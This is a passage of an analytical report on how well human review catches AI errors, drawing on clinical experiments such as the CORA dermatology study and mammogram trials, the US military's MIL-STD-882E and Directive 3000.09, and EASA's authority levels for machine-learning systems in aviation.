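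The errors in this study were CORA's own. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, a detection share of 34%. In all 31, the physician had been right before seeing CORA's answer. In the other 61, the physician either switched from a right answer to a wrong one (17 cases) or started with a wrong answer and never found the right one (44 cases).

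Physicians also overruled CORA when it was correct. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, and with a right answer in 31 where it was wrong. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians achieved with its help. However, these were exam questions, and a doctor with a patient in the room can ask about symptoms and look again at the skin. That might help doctors correct more of CORA's errors and reject fewer of its right answers.

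In two smaller studies, people caught similar shares of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating on 45.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, moderately experienced ones on 24.8% and inexperienced ones on 19.8%. When the suggestions were correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time.

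PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the other study, by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians didn't adequately correct the errors, so roughly 25% to 35% did.

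### A task where review worked

Human review can do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction of about 88% is close to the 90% assumed for doctors in the first hospital in the earlier example.

The task probably explains much of the difference. A clinician who was at the appointment already knows what was said, and a garbled drug name looks wrong on the page. The errors were also so common that reviewers could not expect a clean draft. In simulations, clinicians still needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

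### What the measured shares permit

The table uses these detection shares in the model of expected harm, again with a loss of 10,000 per uncorrected error and a tolerated harm of 10 per decision.

| Reviewers and task | Detection share | Highest permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0.10% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | 0.12% |
| Primary care physicians, draft replies | 25–35% | 0.13–0.15% |
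| Physicians using CORA, dermatology questions | 34% | 0.15% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | 0.18% |
| Reviewers of speech-recognition notes | 88% | 0.81% |
| Assumed earlier for the first hospital | 90% | 1.00% |

In the studies of diagnosis and patient messages, human review justifies allowing the AI system an error rate only 1.2 to 1.8 times what would be allowed without review. Suppose a hospital approves the X-ray program at a 1% error rate because it expects doctors to catch 90% of the errors. If they catch only 34%, the expected harm per decision is 66 instead of 10. A framework that greatly relaxes its requirements whenever a person signs off therefore depends on reviewers catching errors at a rate closer to that of people correcting speech-recognition notes than that of people reading mammograms.

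These percentages may not hold outside the experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Doctors might be more careful with real patients, but less careful when they are busy. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world randomised trial, researchers could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is some evidence that physicians don't copy the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison did not measure how many wrong suggestions they rejected.

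### Why accuracy and agreement are not enough

Many studies report only the combined accuracy of the person and the AI system. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which physicians with a language model often did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not necessarily better than the model alone. A joint score combines the benefit of following good advice with the harm of following bad advice, so it can rise even when the person catches hardly any of the system's errors. Some studies contain no AI errors to catch. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, much like the doctors in the running example, but the AI output was correct for every image.

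Counts of harm can also be misleading. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that in 12 observations a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because the count of 12 leaves out any case where the pathologist would have been wrong with or without AI.

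Agreement rates have a similar gap. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted its recommendation in 79.2% of those. This doesn't seem to be overreliance, because 95.9% of the accepted cases ended with the right diagnosis, compared with 31.7% of the rejected ones. These figures still don't give a detection share, because they don't show how often the clinician and the system agreed on a wrong diagnosis from the start. The rates at which physicians agreed with the AI system in Utah's prescription pilot need the same caution.

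### Warnings and feedback

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether warning people about a system's faults improves their review of its advice. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

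The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, so their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not bias by nationality, partly because some overrode it to suit their own preferences. Pay may also have influenced their choices, since it depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91% against 84.5%). In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

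There is again no detection share. Choosing the man from a given pair may be right on the merits or may be discrimination, and the bias shows up only across many choices. Even a conscientious reviewer who sees one pair at a time would find it hard to catch.

Some also hope that reviewers will learn from results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

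The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. The labels had led them to overestimate the drug's effectiveness for the first group, and treating about 27 patients hadn't corrected the error. Physicians who thought the AI system more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels.

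### Conditions for effective review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must still be an action that would help.

Information is most useful for checking an AI system when it doesn't come from that system. When CORA was wrong and physicians had first answered correctly, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA in the sources it cited, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so this doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in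 which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI system's suggestion before forming their own opinion. Clinicians who answer first may still defer, as the physicians using CORA did when they abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers.

Reviewers also need time and a check that could expose the error. People defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent doing programming tasks, and some of its work contained defects that produced no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often very confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defects, and others saw evidence of them but misread it. More time would have helped only if they had used it to run a different test. The same difficulty arises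 when people approve an agent's actions one prompt at a time.

Competence helps people check AI decisions, but less than one might expect. The most experienced mammogram readers caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but still missed over half. In the middle ear study, otology professors accepted 66% of the recommendations they had initially disagreed with, compared with 84% for senior residents. When the professors still rejected the recommendation, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases.

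Reviewers must also be able to reject an AI recommendation without being penalized. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, regard approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Gaube and colleagues point out that employers can undermine this with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The law may also discourage doctors from using their power to override AI. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

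The last condition, that errors occur often enough to hold people's attention, is the hardest to meet with an accurate system. Errors occurred in 12.5% of CORA's decisions, 22% of the draft replies and 30% of the mammogram suggestions. An X-ray program that met the 0.15% limit in the table would make one error in about 660 images. If reviewers watch such a reliable program less closely, these experiments overstate the share of errors people would catch with any system accurate enough to approve. None of the experiments varied the error rate, so the size of this effect is unknown.

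A hospital could measure the share of errors its doctors catch by regularly planting known errors in their routine work, which would also keep errors frequent. If the doctors caught about a third of 100 planted errors, the estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points.

### Ben Green's objection and the reply

The researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded that people can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies therefore give little protection, but having a human reviewer makes an algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Green writes that such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also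 blame the official who approved the decision.

Green would still allow human review but stop relying on it as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency adopts the algorithm. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly concludes that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that their monitoring prevents harm in the case at hand.

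The hiring and lending experiment supports the first step of Green's argument. After that study, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The general claim that "people can't do it" is too strong, though, since reviewers of speech-recognition notes plainly can. None of these experiments tests the second step, which is about institutions. Testing it would require evidence on whether agencies adopt worse algorithms when a policy provides for human review than they would without such a policy.

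Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails and can create an illusion of control. They propose that organisations design it deliberately as a safety layer and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also spread the work over several levels. A radiologist corrects individual reports, others look for patterns across many patients, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the model. This could catch bias that a recruiter looking at one pair of applicants would miss. They tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Identifying this risk on paper is useful, but it doesn't show that the redesigned oversight would catch more errors.

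The best direct evidence for the reply is a second Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). It gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light that combined the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The extra information may have helped because it came from outside the system under review. It would help less if all the models made the same mistake.

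In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that set out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An organisation that measured only speed or users' opinions would have wrongly judged the interface a success.

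Green therefore agrees with Gaube's group that oversight needs evidence. They differ mainly on what an organisation may do before it has any, and Green's position seems the safer default. In the expected-harm model, it means setting the detection share at zero until someone has measured it, so the X-ray program must reach a 0.1% error rate by itself. However, this rule ignores how well people do without the system. CORA's error rate of 12.5% is far above every limit in the table, yet physicians were wrong 29% of the time without it and 17% of the time with it. When unaided decisions are that unreliable, a regulator should compare the system and its reviewers with current practice as well as with a fixed limit.

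## US military system safety: software control and severity

The US military has to decide how much safety work to do on software that could kill people, so it needs to know whether a human check should count as a safeguard. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out its method. The standard covers all kinds of military equipment and the software inside it. It bases the required work on how bad an accident would be and how much control the software has over the hazard.

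### Severity

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. Engineers grade the possible accident by its severity.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
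| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

Environmental damage also counts toward severity, and any one kind of harm is enough to put a hazard in a category. The top category has no upper limit, so a fault that could kill one driver has the same severity as one that could kill everyone on a transport aircraft.

For most hazards, engineers rate risk by combining severity with probability. A potentially fatal hazard is a High risk if it will probably occur at some point in a vehicle's life, a Serious risk if it is unlikely but possible, and a Medium risk if it is "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Engineers can use the records of thousands of similar brake pipes to estimate how likely one is to burst. Software failure rates are harder to estimate because programmers usually write software for one application and its past record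 is a poor guide. For software, the standard therefore uses the degree of control instead of probability.

### The five control categories

Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the standard, describes the process in four steps. Engineers start with a known hazard, work out how much control the software has over it, and combine that with the severity to find the required work. They then use the results to reassess the risk, or record a risk level for work they didn't do. The control categories are:

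1. Autonomous. The software controls hardware that could cause an accident, and nothing can reliably detect a failure and intervene.
2. Semi-autonomous. The software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also covers software that displays a warning on which an operator must act immediately.
3. Redundant fault tolerant. The software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent mechanisms protect against each hazardous condition. Software that supplies information for critical decisions also belongs here if it has similar protection.
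4. Influential. The software supplies information that helps an operator decide, but the operator doesn't need to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. No safety impact. The software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information.

These categories combine authority, autonomy and protection against faults in a single scale. Engineers can therefore move software into a less demanding category without reducing its authority, by adding an independent mechanism that catches its failures. Requiring an operator to confirm every command does not by itself move software into the "redundant fault tolerant" category, which also requires independent protections.

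### From control and severity to required work

Together, the control category and the severity give a software criticality index, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
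| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a minimum set of tasks, which the standard calls a level of rigor, and a risk level that applies if the tasks are unspecified or incomplete.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
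| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

Software at index 4 needs only safety testing. At index 3, engineers must also analyse what the software is supposed to do and how its parts fit together, however many tests it has passed. When the worst outcome changes from Critical to Marginal, autonomous software moves from index 1 to index 3, skipping index 2, and engineers no longer have to analyse its design or code.

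### An obstacle detector in a truck

Suppose an army truck has software that detects obstacles, and a collision could kill someone. The software might apply the brakes itself, warn a driver who must brake at once, or supply one input among several. The table shows the index for each version and what it would be if the worst outcome were only Critical.

| What the software does | Control category | Index if Catastrophic | Index if Critical |
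|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes by itself, with no backup that could act in time | Autonomous | 1 | 1 |
| Brakes by itself, with an independent backup | Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 |
| Warns a driver who must brake at once | Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 |
| Supplies one of several independent inputs to the driver's decision | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 |
| Supplies information the driver can safely ignore | Influential | 3 | 4 |

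If a collision could be fatal, replacing automatic braking with a warning doesn't reduce the required work. Engineers still have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code. This seems right, given how many errors people missed in the experiments on checking AI decisions. The work falls only when the driver has other, independent ways to learn about the obstacle. Engineers can skip the code analysis if the warning is one of several inputs, and the design analysis too if the driver can safely ignore it.

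Whether the braking software is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on whether a backup has time to intervene if the software fails. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second and slowing by 5 metres per second every second needs 22.5 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes into view 60 metres away, braking must begin within 2.5 seconds, so a backup that takes 1.5 seconds to detect the failure and apply the brakes would be in time. In fog that cuts visibility to 40 metres, braking must begin within about 1.2 seconds, and the same backup would be too late. The software is therefore semi-autonomous in clear weather but autonomous in fog, and engineers should classify it for the worst conditions in which the truck will operate.

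The standard's wording on time is confusing. For warnings, it assumes that the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the driver never has time to spare, which is presumably the opposite of what was intended.

Engineers also need to classify each hazard separately. Software that brakes for a shadow could cause a crash with the truck behind, while software that only warns the driver would cause a false alarm. The two versions have the same index for missing a real obstacle but may have very different indexes for detecting one that isn't there.

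### Who accepts the remaining risk

An official must formally accept the risk of a known hazard before people are exposed to it. MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of official to the Defense Department's acquisition rules. Those rules have traditionally assigned Low and Medium risks to the program manager, Serious risks to the program executive officer, who oversees several programs, and High risks to the military service's top acquisition official. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the equipment's users, equivalent in rank to the official accepting the risk, must also agree. If experience in the field shows that a risk is higher than expected, an official must accept it again.

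These ranks give the software index its force. A manager who doesn't want to pay for the index 1 work on the braking software must record that choice and ask for acceptance of a High risk. The manager can't take the absence of known faults to mean that the software is good. A senior official's signature doesn't make the truck safer, but it records who decided to go ahead without the evidence.

The rule is weaker for software that gives a driver information the driver can supposedly ignore. If nobody does the required work on that software, the program records a Medium risk, even though a collision could be fatal. For hardware, a fatal hazard rates as Medium only if it is Improbable. Nobody has shown that the software fails that rarely, so the rating is reasonable only if the driver would almost always spot the obstacle unaided. Drivers who get used to the software may look less carefully,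 and the software would then have more influence than its category suggests.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The department adds a separate review for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the policy in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Such a weapon is still autonomous if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

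The directive and MIL-STD-882E use "semi-autonomous" differently. A missile defence system that fires by itself while an operator watches is an autonomous weapon under the directive. Its software could still be semi-autonomous under MIL-STD-882E if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. The directive also requires weapons to meet MIL-STD-882E, so one system may need both classifications.

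Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials verify, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for instructions. They also check the legal review and the testing, which must be rigorous enough for the possible consequences of attacking the wrong target. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

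Some weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode of operation
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

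The exemption for defence against sudden attacks is hard to justify by human supervision alone, because an operator facing a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to notice that the system has chosen the wrong target. The better justification is that people could die if the system fails to fire, and that its intended targets are objects. This is weaker if the system could mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

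The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not only on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. A weapon can therefore avoid senior review even if only a procedure keeps it semi-autonomous. Yet MIL-STD-882E ranks training and procedures among the least effective ways to reduce a risk, and advises against relying on them alone when the severity is Catastrophic or Critical. The directive does require commanders to get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that would need review.

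The boundary can also move during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks, because the group the commander selected no longer exists.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. A recent law, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of waivers.

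### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long a weapon may operate, then leave it to choose targets within those limits. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, and the 2023 directive doesn't use the phrase either.

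The phrase has no formal definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. That is a fair reason not to prescribe the same controls for a ship's missile defences and a drone hunting vehicles. But without a definition, officials reviewing a weapon have no fixed level of judgment to compare it with, whereas an engineer using MIL-STD-882E can look up the required work in a table.

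Congress may make the phrase more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would write the review into law. The bill would require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to record how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could give software engineers some of the evidence on failure rates they usually lack.

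The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, from mid-2026, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires a yearly review of it. The update was still pending in July, and the deadline fell around September, so the 2023 rules may no longer be current. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for the military's use of AI.

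### Software that learns

MIL-STD-882E suits software whose behaviour engineers can trace to its requirements, design and code. If a conventional obstacle detector ignores anything shorter than 30 centimetres, an analyst can find the line of code responsible. A neural network's code mostly describes arithmetic that stays the same whatever the network learns. The numerical values it acquires in training determine what it recognises as an obstacle, and an analyst can learn very little from reading them.

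The levels of rigor are less distinct for neural networks. Index 1 differs from index 2 only by requiring code analysis, so a network that passes at index 2 needs little more evidence to pass at index 1. Most of the useful evidence has to come from testing, but the standard describes the testing in the same words for indexes 1, 2 and 3 and doesn't specify a number of trials.

Analysing the architecture is still useful because it can show whether a backup uses the same camera as the main detector. But a backup with separate equipment may not be independent, since two networks trained on the same pictures might both miss a truck under a camouflage net. An assessor who counted them as independent could wrongly move the system from index 1 to index 2.

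Engineers could estimate the probability that learned software will fail, which makes it easier to assess in this respect than the standard assumes. For example, they can run an obstacle detector on thousands of labelled images and measure how often it fails. The estimate holds only for conditions like those in the images, and showing that a failure is Improbable would take about 3 million independent trials without a failure.

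Directive 3000.09 partly fills the gap for weapons. It requires tests to show that AI components are robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram them using new data. After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers must test whether further changes have damaged critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, they must examine the weapon's behaviour in that state. Some changes may require retesting the whole system. The military must also monitor whether changes in the design or surroundings require more testing.

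These rules address software that changes after approval, but they don't specify how much training data is enough or what error rate is acceptable. The directive leaves it to other officials to set minimum reliability levels and provide guidance on testing AI. Europe's aviation regulator goes further, with a method written specifically for learned components. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so its testing rules wouldn't apply to the obstacle detector if the truck carried no weapons. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on the online military purchasing guide AcqNotes, states that engineers must assess hazards from AI as part of the ordinary safety process. For the truck, they would use the same tables as for any other software.

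*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog. Officials said that military AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines.

MIL-STD-882E has changed little since 2012. In June 2026, its GlobalSpec catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1, from September 2023, as the latest version. That change added material on reducing harm to civilians, according to a 2024 briefing from the NDIA, a defence industry association. The briefing also describes a working group that will recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a non-government one, or replace parts of it with references to non-government standards.

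## European aviation: levels of AI authority and the evidence each needs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and other aviation equipment in the EU, has written a method specifically for software that learns. The method gives each system an AI level, which describes how the system and its user divide authority, and an assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do. The AI level concerns only authority, whereas the US military's control categories combine authority with protection against faults.

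The method appears in Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024. It covers only systems that stop learning before approval, and it is guidance rather than law. Even so, EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for products that the existing rules don't fully cover.

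### Who keeps authority at each level

EASA started from the four stages of work described by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, then added the authority kept by the end user, such as a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval.

| AI level | What the AI system does | End user's authority | Example |
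|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user contact and no link to a decision | Not graded | Processing sensor data in the background |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full | Showing a pilot the aircraft's position relative to the runway |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Avoiding obstacles while the aircraft taxis |
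| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to step in for safety | Limited, after an alert | Flying one of several drones watched by a single operator |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None | No example given |

Level 0 is a later addition, which EASA (2026) described in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Its boundary with Level 1 is not entirely clear. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, distinguishes the two levels by whether an end user is in direct contact with the system. But a program can influence a person's decision without such contact. For example, if it discards an unusual engine reading as noise, a mechanic who never uses the program may decide that the engine is sound.

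EASA counts the pilot's authority as full at both Level 1A and Level 2A because the pilot can check every decision and intervene in every action. The experiments on human checking suggest that pilots will not always do so, and the consequences differ by level. A distracted pilot who ignores a Level 1A display misses some information, but an aircraft under a Level 2A taxiing system keeps moving even if the pilot ignores the system.

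The guidance is also inconsistent about automatic actions. In one passage, the end user carries out every action at Level 1. In another, a system may act automatically and remain at Level 1. Yet a system that carries out the pilot's decision, for example by configuring the aircraft for an approach, belongs at Level 2A. A radio assistant that tunes the radio as soon as the pilot accepts its suggestion is therefore hard to classify. EASA tells companies to assume the higher level when in doubt.

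A system gets the highest level it can reach in any of its functions, and it keeps that level permanently. The ambulance dispatch system described earlier, which could act alone only during busy hours, would have its busy-hour level all day. This gives a company the certainty that the Human-AI Governance framework lacks, because the rating depends on what the system can do rather than on how people use it. The disadvantage is that the rating won't change if pilots gradually stop questioning the advice of a Level 1B system.

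### Cooperation and collaboration

Both kinds of Level 2 system can act automatically. At Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the system helps end users achieve their own goals, and the designers decide in advance which tasks it will perform. At Level 2B, which EASA calls collaboration, the person and the system pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they work. They must also communicate and maintain a shared awareness of the situation.

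In EASA's example of collaboration, the AI system manages speed during a descent, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. The designers fix the full set of tasks the system can take on, but at Level 2B the division of those tasks can change during the flight. For instance, the pilot might take back the throttles and hand over another task.

This flexibility creates a new risk that a task goes undone because the pilot expects the system to do it and the system leaves it to the pilot. Designers therefore have to make it clear to the pilot which tasks the system is responsible for at any moment. EASA expects Levels 1A, 1B and 2A to fit within existing aircraft certification rules, but expects Level 2B to require new guidance and possibly changes to technical specifications.

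EASA holds the end user accountable for operations throughout Level 2 and regards current accountability arrangements as unaffected until Level 3. A pilot working with a virtual co-pilot would therefore have partial authority but full accountability, a mismatch of the kind Engin warns about. The mismatch is tolerable if the pilot can intervene in every action in practice, but unfair if the system acts faster than a pilot could judge what it is doing.

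The law on aircraft maintenance shows why Level 3 is a bigger change. At present, a person must sign for finished work and explicitly release the aircraft to service. EASA expects Level 3 to reverse this, so that an aircraft would stay in service until a system found a reason to withdraw it, and would keep flying if the system missed a fault.

### How the two ratings select the objectives

Aviation engineers have long assigned software and electronics an assurance level based on the worst failure they could contribute to. For aircraft equipment, the levels run from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). The scale for air traffic systems is similar but uses numbers.

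The proportionality chapter of Issue 02 applies both ratings to a list of about 130 objectives. The AI level determines which objectives are relevant. Some apply to every system from Level 1A to 2B, others start at 1B or 2A, and a few apply only at 2B. The assurance level determines whether meeting a relevant objective is left to the company, required, or required "with independence", which means that someone other than the developer checks the work.

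Raising the AI level mainly adds objectives about how people and the system work together. A Level 2 system must build its own representation of the situation, and its designers must show in user trials that it matches the pilot's understanding. At Level 2B, the system must also support shared awareness, propose alternatives and accept changes to the division of tasks.

Lowering the assurance level mainly relaxes the technical objectives. At the two lowest of the chapter's five assurance levels, EASA appears to let the company decide whether to meet several of the hardest ones. These include numerical limits on how badly a model might perform on new data, analysis of whether the learning algorithm gives stable results, and automatic checks that the inputs stay within the approved conditions. Every company must still complete the initial analysis of the system's purpose, safety, security and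 ethics.

EASA does not currently accept machine learning in the most dangerous functions, however much evidence a company provides. It will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in aircraft parts at assurance level C or D. It limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D. Companies also can't follow the common engineering practice of lowering a part's assurance level because of the design around it. EASA set these limits because it doesn't yet have accepted ways to meet some objectives at the higher levels. The US military standard, by contrast, assigns its most demanding tasks to software with the most dangerous functions and lets a senior official accept the risk if those tasks are incomplete.

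The limit is slightly stricter for air traffic software than for aircraft software. The chapter puts level C aircraft software in the same column as level 2 air traffic software, but EASA accepts learned components only in the aircraft software.

Testing alone can't fill the gap. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone operators, the rules that EASA proposed in 2025 define an "extremely improbable" hazard as one expected less than once in a billion operating hours. By the rule of three used earlier, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. For conventional software, regulators rely on a disciplined development process to remove errors instead of calculating a failure rate, and machine learning needs an equivalent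 process.

EASA notes that a Level 1A system, which only presents information, may still be safety-critical. Its low authority reduces the number of human factors objectives, but the company must still show that the information is correct.

### Evidence from training to the cockpit

EASA's learning assurance replaces the parts of software assurance that don't work for learned models. It is meant to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on new data and in difficult conditions.

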